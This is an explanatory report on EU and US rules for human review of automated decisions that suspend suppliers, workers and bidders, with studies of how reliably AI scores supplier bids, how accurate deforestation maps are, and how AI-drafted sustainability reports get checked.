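A risk score seems to fall on the wrong side of that line because it rates the supplier, not the offer. But a rancher who sells cattle is selling goods, and it would be a stretch to call that access to work. A self-employed lorry driver who carries the cattle has a much stronger case. The Commission's examples leave some doubt. It counts sole traders as natural persons even in their commercial activity, yet it says that a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if the system uses only business data.

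A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer because, according to the European Commission, human involvement does not change what a system is for. It can matter only as evidence that the system does a minor job. The Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system if it poses no significant risk and performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepares for an assessment. Software that sorts photographers' files by date could qualify, but software that produces a shortlist would not, even if an editor makes the final choice. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as reliability, never qualifies. Splitting the job between several agents does not avoid the high-risk class either, because the Commission would assess their combined effect on the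 decision.

These guidelines were a draft for consultation in May 2026, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft on 12 November. Companies can use them to predict how the Commission will read the law, but the final version may differ, and only the courts can settle what the Act means.

### Sole traders, companies and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation protects only natural persons. Recital 14, part of its introductory text, excludes data about companies themselves, including their names and contact details.

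Two ranchers both score 87, but one trades in her own name and the other through a limited company. If the buyer's software suspends both without human involvement, the first can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR if losing this customer affects her seriously enough. The second generally cannot, even if he owns the whole company and loses just as much income. The first can rely on the GDPR even if she lives in Brazil, as long as the buyer handles her data in the course of its business at an establishment in the EU.

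Article 22 makes exceptions that let a company decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A human then gets involved after the decision, and only if the person asks. The buyer would have trouble showing that suspending the rancher without a review is *necessary* for a contract, since it could have someone read her file first.

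In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to state more clearly when automated decisions are allowed. A company that relies on the article should check whether that change has become law.

Many buyers get their scores from outside firms, which raises the question of who makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

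The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give. The Court left it to the German court to check whether national law validly permitted such scoring.

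If a firm that sells risk scores on suppliers gives the first rancher 87, and buyers nearly always drop anyone above 80, the judgment means that the firm may itself be making automated decisions about her. It would then need to meet one of the three exceptions and, if she asked, give her meaningful information about the logic of the score. Sign-off by someone in the buyer's purchasing department would not necessarily remove these duties, because the Court looked at how strongly the score determined the outcome.

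It gave no percentage, though. If a reviewer agrees with 98% of the flags, she may be rubber-stamping them, or the software may be very accurate. A company that wants to show real review therefore needs evidence beyond the agreement rate, such as records of what the reviewer consulted and why she sometimes disagreed. SCHUFA also does not directly decide what happens when the same company produces the score and reviews it. The Amsterdam court of appeal had dealt with that situation eight months earlier.

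### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023 the court ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted to know how the companies' software had treated them. Some had lost access to Uber after the company accused them of fraud.

Uber denied that a computer had dismissed anyone. It said that its software looked for signs of fraud, that staff in a specialist risk team then examined the case, and that two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. On paper this was a human checkpoint, and a lower court had accepted Uber's explanation in 2021.

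Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Uber had not shown the appeal court how qualified its reviewers were or what they knew, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before the decisions. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic, so it treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

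In the other Uber case, the court also applied Article 22 to the software that matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and in the Ola case to drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". These fraud scores are close to supplier risk scores, except that a driver is always an individual.

The court ordered the companies to give drivers meaningful information about the automated decisions. The companies did not have to publish their algorithms, but they had to explain which factors counted and how. They could not withhold all of this information by citing trade secrets. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not complied with the order for two drivers and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties.

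If a sole trader sues, the meat buyer will have to show what its reviewer did, and a log entry reading "approved, 14:32" is weak evidence. The buyer should be able to produce the reviewer's training record, the file she saw, and records of any contact with the supplier and of cases in which she rejected the software's advice. However, the court did not measure whether reviewers catch errors. A well-qualified reviewer who reads every file might satisfy the legal test and still miss most of the false flags, a problem studied directly in laboratory experiments.

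### When platforms remove workers and sellers

The EU has since adopted a stricter rule for people like the Uber drivers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers digital platforms, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, that organise individuals' work and use automated systems to monitor or manage them. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract, whether that person is self-employed or an employee. A platform that automatically suspends someone's account and lets them object later would break the rule.

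Under Article 11, the platform must give written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect. The driver can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the driver's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive generally binds private companies only through such laws, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline may not yet be able to enforce these rights against a platform. The GDPR is a regulation, so it binds platforms directly.

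The directive does not cover ordinary purchasing. A slaughterhouse that buys cattle from a farmer is not organising the farmer's work. But a logistics company that assigns deliveries to self-employed couriers through an app might well be a platform. A person would then have to decide every suspension, even if the company treats suspensions as supplier management.

Businesses that sell to consumers through a marketplace have different rights, which protect companies as well as sole traders. Under Regulation 2019/1150, which has applied since July 2020, a marketplace that suspends a seller must state its reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. If it ends the relationship, it must usually give at least 30 days' notice. It must also let the seller clarify the facts through a free internal complaints system, though small platforms do not need to have one. The regulation does not require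 a person to make the original decision.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows software to suspend a marketplace seller and requires human involvement only if the seller complains. Under Article 20, a seller suspended for illegal content or for breaking the marketplace's terms can complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months. The platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Small platforms are again generally exempt.

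The Commission's November 2025 proposal would also repeal Regulation 2019/1150, on the ground that newer laws cover much of the same matter. Some articles would remain in force for a transitional period.

A supplier that sells directly to a manufacturer gets none of these protections. It has to rely on its contract, on general contract and competition law, and on whatever appeal the buyer offers.

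### Excluding bidders from public contracts

Public buyers have less freedom because they spend public money and must treat bidders equally. Article 57 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive lists the grounds on which they can exclude a firm. Some grounds require exclusion, such as a final conviction for corruption, fraud or child labour. Others generally let the buyer choose, such as grave professional misconduct, breaches of environmental or labour law, and serious failures in an earlier public contract. A high risk score is not one of the listed grounds, so at most it is a reason to look for evidence of one.

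Even when a ground for exclusion applies, a firm can usually avoid exclusion through "self-cleaning". It must show that it has paid or promised to pay compensation for any damage, actively helped investigators clarify what happened, and taken concrete measures to prevent a repeat, such as replacing managers or introducing new controls. The authority must weigh these measures against the seriousness of the misconduct. It cannot exclude the firm if the measures are sufficient, and it must give reasons if it finds them insufficient.

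Exclusion also has a time limit. It can last up to five years from the conviction under the mandatory grounds and up to three years from the event under the optional ones, unless a court judgment has set another period. A private buyer's blocklist may have no end date.

In the 2019 *Delta* case, the Court of Justice held that an authority must make its own assessment of a bidder's conduct and cannot simply adopt another authority's conclusion. A Romanian authority had excluded a bidder because another authority had ended an earlier contract with it over an undeclared subcontractor. An authority that copied its conclusion from a vendor's database would be open to a similar objection.

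Article 57 does not mention AI or expressly require a human to make the assessment. But it would be hard to judge with software whether a new compliance department makes a convicted firm trustworthy, and somebody has to defend the reasons if the bidder goes to court. For EU funds, the rules do name a person, the authorising officer (see the first section).

### Debarment in the United States

US federal law is more explicit about who decides. A debarred firm cannot receive new federal contracts, usually for up to three years. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal purchasing, gives the decision to debar to a "suspending and debarring official", who is the head of an agency or someone the head has designated.

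1. An agency's staff or investigators refer a case to the official with the evidence.
2. If the official sees a case for debarment, the agency sends the firm a notice of proposed debarment with the reasons.
3. The firm has 30 days to reply in person, in writing or through a representative. It can dispute the facts or show that it has dealt with the problem.
4. If the reply raises a genuine dispute over important facts, and the case does not rest on a conviction or civil judgment, the agency holds a fact-finding proceeding.
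5. The official decides in writing. The evidence must make the cause for debarment more likely than not, and even then debarment is optional. The official has to consider whether the firm is a responsible business partner now, since the purpose is to protect the government and not to punish.

Since 2025 the government has been rewriting the regulation, so a firm that receives a notice should check the wording its agency currently applies.

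The procedure is slower than the score-and-sign process at the meat buyer, but it has a similar weakness. The firm cannot receive new contracts from the moment it gets the notice, before it has replied. At least a person has looked at the case before the notice goes out, which would not be true of a system that froze orders at a score of 80.

The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee, which coordinates the agencies, reports yearly counts to Congress. In fiscal years 2016 to 2019, agencies proposed roughly 1,400 to 1,900 debarments a year and imposed roughly 1,200 to 1,700. The difference does not show how often a firm's reply changed the official's mind, because a debarment proposed in September may be imposed in the next fiscal year, some cases end in an agreement under which the firm accepts monitoring, and some firms never reply. The counts also leave out referrals that officials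 dropped before sending a notice.

The exclusion figures can show that the government handles few enough exclusions to give each one individual attention, but not whether officials decided correctly. They also do not test human review of AI recommendations. A buyer that wants to learn from its own procedure should also record how many suppliers replied, what new evidence they sent, and how often that evidence led the reviewer to change the outcome.

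### Suspending a supplier under the due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes closest to regulating the meat buyer's decision. It requires very large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm in their own operations and those of their business partners, and to act on what they find. Directive 2026/470 amended it in February 2026 and has been in force since 18 March. The National Law Review's *Corporate Reporting and Due Diligence Entering a New Era in the EU* (2026) reports that the amended directive now covers companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover. CDX's *EU Council Adopts Final Omnibus I Package* (2026) reports that member states have until 26 July 2028 to adopt it and companies must comply from July 2029, so as of December 2026 it does not yet bind any buyer.

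The original 2024 text required a company to end a relationship if the harm was severe and nothing else had worked. The amendment removed this duty. JD Supra's *Simplification of EU Sustainability Legislation* (2026) explains that the company can now suspend the relationship temporarily and has legal protection while it carries out a corrective action plan. The amendment also caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover.

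Before a company suspends business with a supplier, it has to try to prevent or end the harm, for instance by agreeing a plan with the supplier. It must also consider whether suspension would cause manifestly worse harm than the violation. If a garment factory underpays its 800 workers and would close without the buyer's orders, suspension could leave all of them without pay. If the company does suspend, it has to give reasonable notice, take steps to limit the damage and keep the decision under review.

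This makes a recommendation like "score 87, suspend" a poor fit for the directive. The score estimates how likely a violation is, but not what suspension would do to the workers or whether a plan could succeed. The directive does not require a named person to sign, but somebody has to collect the missing information, and the buyer should show it on the reviewer's screen.

The amendment weakened one source of such information by removing companies' specific duty to consult workers, communities and other stakeholders when they decide to suspend or end a relationship. A buyer can still consult them, and should if it wants to know what would happen to the 800 workers.

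### Responsibility for the sustainability statement

ESG reporting law instead makes a group of people responsible for the finished report and lets them decide how to check it.

Large companies in the EU publish a sustainability statement as part of their management report. DLA Piper's *EU Omnibus I Directive amending CSRD and CSDDD entered into force* (2026) puts the new reporting thresholds at more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to adopt the change. Many companies that expected to report will no longer have to, though they may still receive questions from customers that must report.

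Article 33 of the EU's Accounting Directive makes the members of a company's management and supervisory bodies collectively responsible for drawing up and publishing the management report correctly, including the sustainability statement within it. They can delegate the work to staff or software, but they remain responsible. If the kilowatt-hour mistake makes the published total misleading, the board cannot use the software as an excuse.

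An outside auditor must also give limited assurance on the statement. This adds a second human judgement but does not relieve the board of its responsibility.

The law doesn't require anyone to approve each AI-drafted paragraph or supplier figure. A rule that the head of sustainability signs off on every emissions total is company policy. Such a rule is sensible because a board that approves several hundred pages in an afternoon cannot check the electricity bills itself and depends on somebody who has checked them.

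### Legal duties by type of decision

The table gives the position in December 2026. Where it shows no legal duty to involve a person, a sign-off is company policy.

| Decision | Affected party | Human role the law requires | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a corporate supplier | The company | None in general; sign-off is company policy | The contract and the buyer's own rules. From July 2029 the largest companies must also weigh the harm and give notice (due diligence directive) |
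| Suspending a sole trader on an automated score | The individual | Real human involvement before the decision, or an exception; under the contract and consent exceptions, human intervention on request | GDPR, Article 22 |
| Selecting freelancers with high-risk AI | The individual | Competent overseers who can override the system; no approval of each decision | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from 2 December 2027 |
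| Suspending a platform worker's account | The worker, employed or self-employed | A person takes the decision; the platform reviews it on request | Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11, through national law |
| Suspending a marketplace seller | The seller, including companies | None for the first decision; qualified staff supervise complaints about illegal content or breaches of terms | Digital Services Act, Article 20; Regulation 2019/1150 for reasons and notice |
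| Excluding a bidder from an EU public contract | The bidder | The authority makes its own assessment and considers self-cleaning; no express rule that a human do it | Directive 2014/24, Article 57 |
| Debarring a US federal contractor | The contractor | A designated official decides after notice and a chance to reply | Federal Acquisition Regulation, subpart 9.4 |
| Publishing a sustainability statement | Investors and other readers | The board is collectively responsible; an outside auditor gives limited assurance | Accounting Directive, Articles 33 and 34 |
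| Approving one AI-drafted ESG paragraph or figure | Readers of the report | None; sign-off is company policy | The company's own rules |
| Placing a routine order or clearing a corporate supplier | The supplier; people harmed by a missed violation | None in general; sign-off is company policy | The company's own rules |

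## Tests of AI judgement on supplier files

A reviewer who must sign off on an AI's decision needs to know where the AI tends to go wrong. If it checks certificates reliably but misjudges bidders' experience, she should spend most of her time on their experience. Researchers have compared AI scores with those of professional buyers, and forest maps with what grows on the ground.

### Supplier bids in Ohio

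McKinley, Dohmen and Castillo's *Do Humans and GAI See Eye to Eye?* (*Journal of Business Logistics*, 2026) compares language models with experienced procurement staff, using 123 proposals from 31 IT projects for which the State of Ohio sought suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Many of the bids were long and called for judgement, not just arithmetic. OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1, all from the first half of 2025, scored the proposals repeatedly.

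Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers*, a summary of the study, distinguishes compliance from differentiation. Compliance means meeting the minimum requirements, such as holding the right certificates and attaching the required documents. Here the models' agreement with the human scorers was "relatively high", and their scores changed little from run to run. Differentiation covers what makes one qualified bidder better than another, such as past experience, innovation or a convincing plan for the work. On these points the models could give the same proposal meaningfully different scores in different runs, even with the same prompt.

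The reason is probably that the file contains the answers to compliance questions, such as whether a bid includes a security certificate. Whether a plan for moving a state agency's records to a new system is realistic depends on dozens of details and how the scorer weighs them. Language models generate text partly at random, so one run might start with the bidder's impressive client list and another with its thin staffing, and each might then produce a score that fits its opening.

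Agreement on compliance is also easier to reach because most serious bidders meet the minimum. If 95 of 100 bids meet it, a model that passes every bid will agree 95% of the time with a buyer who makes no mistakes.

Other tests suggest that simple questions do not always produce stable answers. *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (2026) found material variation even in simple evaluation tasks. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier had language models grade machine-written text and found that, in the worst case, the scores were almost arbitrary from one run to the next. A buyer should therefore repeat its own compliance questions many times before relying on a single answer.

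Supply Chain Now recommends that AI screen bids for compliance and that people lead on differentiation. This is sensible, but failing a mandatory requirement can disqualify a bidder, so a person should check every such failure before it takes effect, even if the software is usually right.

### Sending unstable scores to a reviewer

The summary also suggests treating disagreement between repeated runs as a sign that the proposal may be ambiguous or complex and that a person should look at it more closely.

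Suppose a buyer runs two bids through a model five times each. The first scores 78, 80, 79, 81 and 77, and the second scores 55, 82, 70, 91 and 62. Their averages are 79 and 72, but the second bid's scores span 36 points. A buyer that ran the model only once might have seen the 91 and ranked the second bid first. A rule that sends any bid with a spread of more than 10 points to a reviewer would apply to the second bid.

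But a fixed limit can pick the wrong cases. If the shortlist includes every bid above 50, both bids make it in every run, so the spread doesn't affect the shortlist. If a third bid scores between 76 and 80, it counts as stable under the rule, even though it could rank above the first bid in some runs and below it in others. The buyer should compare the spread with the distance to the threshold or to the nearest competitor.

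A buyer can also average the scores from repeated runs. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) did this with five runs per proposal, because earlier research had found that averages match human judgements better than single scores do. The buyer should still keep the individual scores, since an average of 72 can include scores as far apart as 55 and 91.

Scoring the same bid repeatedly won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. To test whether unstable scores are a useful sign of error, a buyer could have experienced staff score some stable and some unstable bids without seeing the AI's scores. If the AI's scores differ from the staff's just as much on the stable bids, the rule that refers unstable bids to staff is sending them the wrong files.

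### Cohen's kappa and a test on Vietnamese suppliers

Akbar and Şimşek (2026), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multicriteria Decision-Making for Supplier Selection*, rated 362 Vietnamese textile and clothing companies on 64 features and combined these into scores for cost, delivery, quality, service, customer service and sustainability. Their system accepted 23 companies (6.4%) and marked the other 339 for further evaluation. Its selection decisions agreed with those of human experts 78.3% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.672.

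Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. Suppose experts also accepted 23 of the 362 companies. A system that accepted nobody would agree with them on the other 339, or 93.6%, without having assessed anything. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *pₒ*, with the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*, if both sides kept their usual proportions of each answer but gave them at random:

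**κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)**

For the system that accepts nobody, *pₒ* and *pₑ* are both 93.6%, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. A kappa of 0.672, which Akbar and Şimşek call substantial, is about two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance.

The two published figures imply a chance agreement of about 34%, roughly what three equally common ratings would produce. If the only options were to accept or not accept a company, chance agreement would be that low only if one side accepted most companies and the other rejected most, and the two could not then agree on 78% of them. The figures must therefore measure something other than agreement on which 23 companies to accept, perhaps ratings on a finer scale.

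This is also a weak test of a language model, because a weighted formula calculated the scores and DistilGPT-2, a small model from 2019, only turned them into written explanations. Even if reviewers find an explanation persuasive, they still have to ask whether the weights make sense. If people must evaluate the 339 remaining companies, the system saves them little work.

In *Can large language models evaluate suppliers' qualifications of complex production lines?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) used data from a large Chinese manufacturer and had ChatGPT and GLM, a Chinese model family, rate suppliers and explain the ratings. The models retrieved relevant documents and then reasoned step by step. Li and colleagues report accurate ratings and useful explanations, but they relied partly on language models to measure the quality of the output, and a model used as a judge can be as unstable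 as the one it is judging. The names ChatGPT and GLM also cover several generations of models, so a buyer can't assume that its version would perform the same way.

### When experts disagree with each other

All of these studies measure AI against human judgement, which is itself inconsistent. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found an average agreement of only 0.242 between reviewers of British research grants, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Members of the panels that made the later assessments reached 0.381. If two buyers disagree this much about bids, an AI cannot match both, and low agreement with either one doesn't prove that the AI is wrong.

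The paper also notes that language models tend to give higher scores than experts do. This matters little if a buyer only wants to rank suppliers, but too many suppliers will pass a fixed threshold.

No one appears to have repeated the Ohio test with newer models. The nearest evidence concerns research proposals. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts and several language models, including Claude 4.8 and Qwen3.6-27B, scored 50 AI-generated proposals. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56. The three best models' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, which the paper describes as comparable.

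This comparison makes the models look slightly better than they are, because an average of two experts is steadier than either expert alone, so it is easier to match. A third expert who correlated at 0.56 with each of the other two would correlate at about 0.63 with their average. With only 50 proposals, the gap between 0.59 and 0.63 could easily be due to chance. The models may be nearly as good as another expert at this task, but neither the experts nor the models knew which proposals would lead to good research.

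A choice among supplier bids is correct if the chosen company later does the work well. Even a buyer with complete records can only partly check this. If each of the 31 Ohio projects had one winner, the other 92 proposals never became contracts, and nobody knows how those bidders would have performed. If the AI preferred a losing proposal, the buyer cannot tell whether it spotted something the staff had missed.

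Excluding a supplier differs from scoring proposals because a supplier that uses forced labour has good reason to hide it, while a bidder wants its proposal to be understood. A model can correctly confirm that a file contains a labour certificate even if the certificate is forged. The Ohio scorers also compared companies that mostly met the requirements, while exclusion software has to find a few violators among thousands of suppliers. A buyer therefore needs to know how often the software flags compliant suppliers and how often it misses violators.

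### Shade-grown coffee on forest maps

Satellite monitoring of farms allows a more direct test because researchers can check what grows on the land. The EU Deforestation Regulation bans coffee, cocoa, cattle and several other products from the EU market if they come from land deforested after 31 December 2020. The regulation is expected to apply to large companies from 30 December 2026 and to micro and small ones from 30 June 2027, according to Reuters' *Coffee traders launch satellite-based programme to track deforestation* (2026).

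Software checks a farm by comparing the plot's coordinates with a map of where forest stood in 2020. Many farmers grow coffee and cocoa under taller trees, and from above such a plot "really look[s] like a forest", according to a researcher quoted in Mongabay's *Researchers find concerning gaps in global maps used for EUDR compliance* (2025). If the map shows forest and a later survey finds coffee, the farmer seems to have cleared the forest, even if the coffee has been there for 40 years. Pruning or replanting the shade trees can also look like deforestation.

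Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*, compared the European Commission's forest map with reference samples from across the continent. The first version of the map misclassified 43% of the samples and the second version 10%. The team's own map, which a deep learning model produced from satellite images, misclassified 4%. That figure overstates how well the map finds tree crops such as coffee, cocoa and oil palm, because the map missed about a third of the area they cover.

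The team also looked at historical images of land now planted with tree crops where satellites had recorded a loss of tree cover. In 36% of the sampled cases, someone had cleared forest to plant the crops. In another 35%, farmers had replanted or managed an existing plantation. Across these two groups, a buyer that treated every loss as deforestation would have been wrong about half the time. The losses happened between 2000 and 2020, so the figures illustrate the problem but are not a false-flag rate under the new rules.

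For coffee, the error can be much larger than 10%. The Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *New mapping system ends farm mislabeling, protecting coffee and cacao trade* reports that the EU's main reference map classifies more than half of the coffee zones in Colombia, Guatemala and Mexico as forest. The Alliance promotes its own data for improving such maps, and some of the land in a coffee zone may really be forest. But Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem in Colombia. The second version of the Commission's map classified large oil palm plantations well there but still often labelled small coffee plots as forest. Between the first and second versions, the area where the Commission's map disagreed with Jiang and colleagues' map fell by 53.4% in Brazil but only 12.4% in Colombia. A reviewer checking a Colombian coffee farm should therefore not rely on an average for the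 whole continent.

For *Avoiding Access Inequity Due to classification errors in zero-deforestation value chains* (2025), Gallemore, Berecha and colleagues visited coffee regions in Ethiopia and Tanzania and compared known locations with five global land-cover datasets. In some areas, the datasets often labelled coffee as forest, especially where it grew in shade. *Is sub-metre resolution necessary for cocoa mapping?* (2026) describes similar confusion between cocoa and forest and warns that it can cause errors in both directions. If a map labels forest as cocoa, a buyer may miss later deforestation there.

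Paying for a specialised service doesn't remove the uncertainty. *Compliance in every cup?* (Patterson, 2026) describes how the research group AidData tested six deforestation detection services on coffee plots in Honduras. All six found no deforestation at more than 80% of the sites. Their results conflicted at every other site, so at least one service was wrong each time. Whether a farmer gets flagged can therefore depend on which service the buyer uses. The people who checked the sites by hand could not always tell which services were right, even with drone images.

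This makes it hard to give a reviewer a simple rule. If she trusts only flags on which all six services agree, she will reject every flag in the Honduran sample, including any correct ones. If she accepts a flag from any one service, she will suspend farmers even when only the most sensitive service flags them. She may have to ask the farmer for old photographs, planting records or a visit, and accept that some cases will remain unclear.

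Better local data seems to help. In *Mitigating False Positives in Agroforestry Supply Chains* (2026), the development organisation Solidaridad reports that it reduced false positives to 4–11% in coffee and cocoa projects by combining high-resolution images and machine learning with field checks. Solidaridad is assessing its own method. If the figures refer to the share of compliant plots that the method flags, the range includes the 5% used in the earlier hypothetical example of 10,000 suppliers. At 11%, the software in that example would produce 1,089 false flags, more than twice as many as at 5%, alongside 90 correct ones.

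Việt Nam uses disagreement between maps to decide which areas people should check. A buyer could use disagreement between AI runs in the same way. Việt Nam News' *VN speeds up 2020 forest map to support compliance with EUDR* reports results from 13 provinces. All data sources agreed on 54.2% of the mapped area, and 45% needed further verification. The other 0.8% was high-risk, and local authorities checked all of it in person. If a company sent every disagreement to a reviewer, she would have to check almost half of this map, so the company would need another way to decide which cases are urgent.

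### Sanctions lists and forced labour

A buyer cannot apply these rates to software that screens suppliers for sanctions or forced labour, because that software works with names, ownership records and documents instead of images.

In sanctions screening, software often flags a supplier wrongly because it shares a name with someone on the list. A reviewer can usually settle this by checking a registration number or a date of birth. As in the earlier example, few suppliers are on such a list, so most flags may be false even if the software rarely flags an innocent firm. The buyer should ask the vendor what share of its flags are false, and what share of listed firms the software misses when their names are misspelt or they operate through a subsidiary.

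Software that flags forced labour is harder to test because inspections can miss the abuse. If inspectors visit a flagged factory and find nothing, the flag may have been false, or managers may have coached the workers and hidden the records. A vendor that counts every clean inspection as a false flag will overstate its software's errors. Before relying on any error rate, a buyer should ask who visited the factories, whether they spoke to workers in private, and whether they also inspected some factories that the software had cleared.

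## Human review of AI-assisted sustainability reports

Forced labour is hard to verify because managers can hide it. Most figures in a sustainability report are easier to check because they should be traceable to a document, such as an electricity bill or a supplier's spreadsheet. But few of the people who approve the report open those documents. The board sees a supplier's emissions only as part of one total in a report that may run to 200 pages, and a language model may have written the sentence that reports the total.

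### From the supplier's spreadsheet to the auditor

Companies divide the work in different ways. In a large company it might look like this:

| Step | Reviewer | What the reviewer sees | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier data | Data analyst | The supplier's spreadsheet or questionnaire | Wrong unit, year or part of the business |
| Estimates for missing data | Carbon accountant | Spending and average emission factors | A factor that does not fit the supplier |
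| Choice of material topics | Sustainability manager | A scored list of topics | Omission of an important topic |
| Drafting | Head of sustainability | Finished text and totals | A claim without a source |
| Internal control | Finance controller | Totals, last year's figures, approval records | A wrong input that adds up correctly |
| Board approval | Directors | The near-final report and a summary | Anything the earlier reviewers missed |
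| Limited assurance | Outside auditor | The report, staff explanations, selected documents | An error in a figure the auditor did not select |

The data analyst is often the only person who sees the supplier's own file, so she has the best chance of noticing a wrong unit or definition. Spotting these errors takes more skill than it seems to. Forster, Keil and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing corporate sustainability with large language models*, needed correct figures from company reports to test their software. They first tried trained university students, who frequently mixed up definitions or units, so they went back to experienced researchers. Each figure took about 15 to 20 minutes. At that speed, checking the 180 indicators that the average large European company disclosed in 2023 would take 45 to 60 hours. The researchers probably spent much of their time searching long PDFs, and an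 analyst with the right spreadsheet open would be faster.

Many suppliers send no emissions figures. The software can then estimate a supplier's emissions by multiplying what the buyer spent with it by the industry's average emissions per euro. If the buyer spends €1 million on steel and the average is 2 kilograms per euro, the estimate is 2,000 tonnes, even if this supplier melts scrap in an electric furnace and emits far less. If the supplier raises its prices by 10% and the buyer purchases the same amount of steel, the estimate also rises by 10%.

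A carbon accountant can question the emission factor behind a figure only if she knows the figure is an estimate. *Scope3Trace* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of corporate emissions that labels derived values as directly extracted, modelled or estimated. A buyer should keep a similar label on each figure until the report is final, because a total doesn't show whether 2,000 tonnes came from a meter reading or was estimated from an invoice.

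The choice of topics is harder to review because the error is something missing. EU rules require a "double materiality" assessment of how sustainability issues affect a company's finances and how the company affects people and the environment. In *Double Materiality in Practice*, Nahrstedt (2026) found that 241 large listed EU companies judged moderately fewer topics material in their 2025 reports than in their 2024 ones. That could mean sharper judgement or more omissions. Nahrstedt also points out that earlier research relied on industry averages, which cannot capture a company's own assessment. A language model that suggests the usual topics for an industry would have the same weakness. If a clothing company owns a tannery beside a river and its list of topics omits water pollution, later reviewers will have no pollution figure to check.

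### Why a fluent draft can hide an unsupported figure

Suppose a company gives its language model a spreadsheet showing that emissions from purchased goods rose by 4%. The model writes that they rose by 4% "due to higher production volumes", because reports often give that reason. The head of sustainability reads a clear sentence that fits the rest of the page, and its wording doesn't show that only the 4% came from the spreadsheet and the explanation has no source.

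An AI draft can misstate figures in the same way. If suppliers that account for 85% of spending have signed the company's code of conduct, the draft may say that 85% of suppliers have signed it, when the true share by number could be 40%. A reviewer who checks the source file will find the 85% there and may miss the error unless she also reads the column heading.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing ESG Disclosure Quality in Accounting* (2026), a research review, warns that AI can produce polished but superficial narratives. It also cites evidence that companies often improve readability more in promotional sections, such as executive summaries, than in sections with important figures. A reviewer should therefore be able to click on any number or stated cause and see the passage that supports it. If there is none, the sentence should go back to the team.

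The finance controller can confirm that the totals add up, that the right people have signed and that someone has explained large changes since last year. These checks find broken formulas and missing approvals, but they can miss a wrong input because the totals still add up.

The directors, who remain legally responsible for the statement, depend on these earlier checks. They can still ask how much of the emissions total is estimated, which methods changed since last year, and which figures a reviewer disputed. A good summary would already include this information.

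### Limited assurance in practice

Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability, reports that companies use the Big Four accounting firms for the outside checks that EU rules require. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks staff how they prepared the report, looks for figures that seem implausible compared with last year's, and checks some figures against source documents. Only errors large enough to influence readers count as material. Reasonable assurance, which is closer to a financial audit, involves more testing and a positive statement that the report is correct in all material respects. It is still rare for sustainability reports.

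If an auditor draws 25 of 2,000 supplier figures at random, each has a 1.25% chance of selection, so a clean statement is weak evidence about any single supplier. Choosing the largest figures works better, but only for errors that make a figure too big.

A reviewer who asks why emissions rose needs the production records to check the answer. If the sustainability team passes her question to the language model that wrote the report, she may get back "higher production volumes", which would agree with the report because it came from the same model.

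### Kilograms read as tonnes

Suppose a supplier emitted 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year. The supplier enters this in kilograms, as 1,000,000, and the buyer's software reads it as tonnes. The buyer buys a fifth of the supplier's output, so it records 200,000 tonnes instead of 200. The buyer's true total for all 2,000 suppliers is 5 million tonnes, the same as the year before, so the mistake raises the total by 4%.

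| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digits against the supplier's file | 1,000,000 with 1,000,000 | Passes the error |
| Recalculation | A fifth of 1,000,000 with 200,000 | Passes the error |
| Total against last year, with a 10% limit | 5.2 million tonnes with 5 million | Passes the error |
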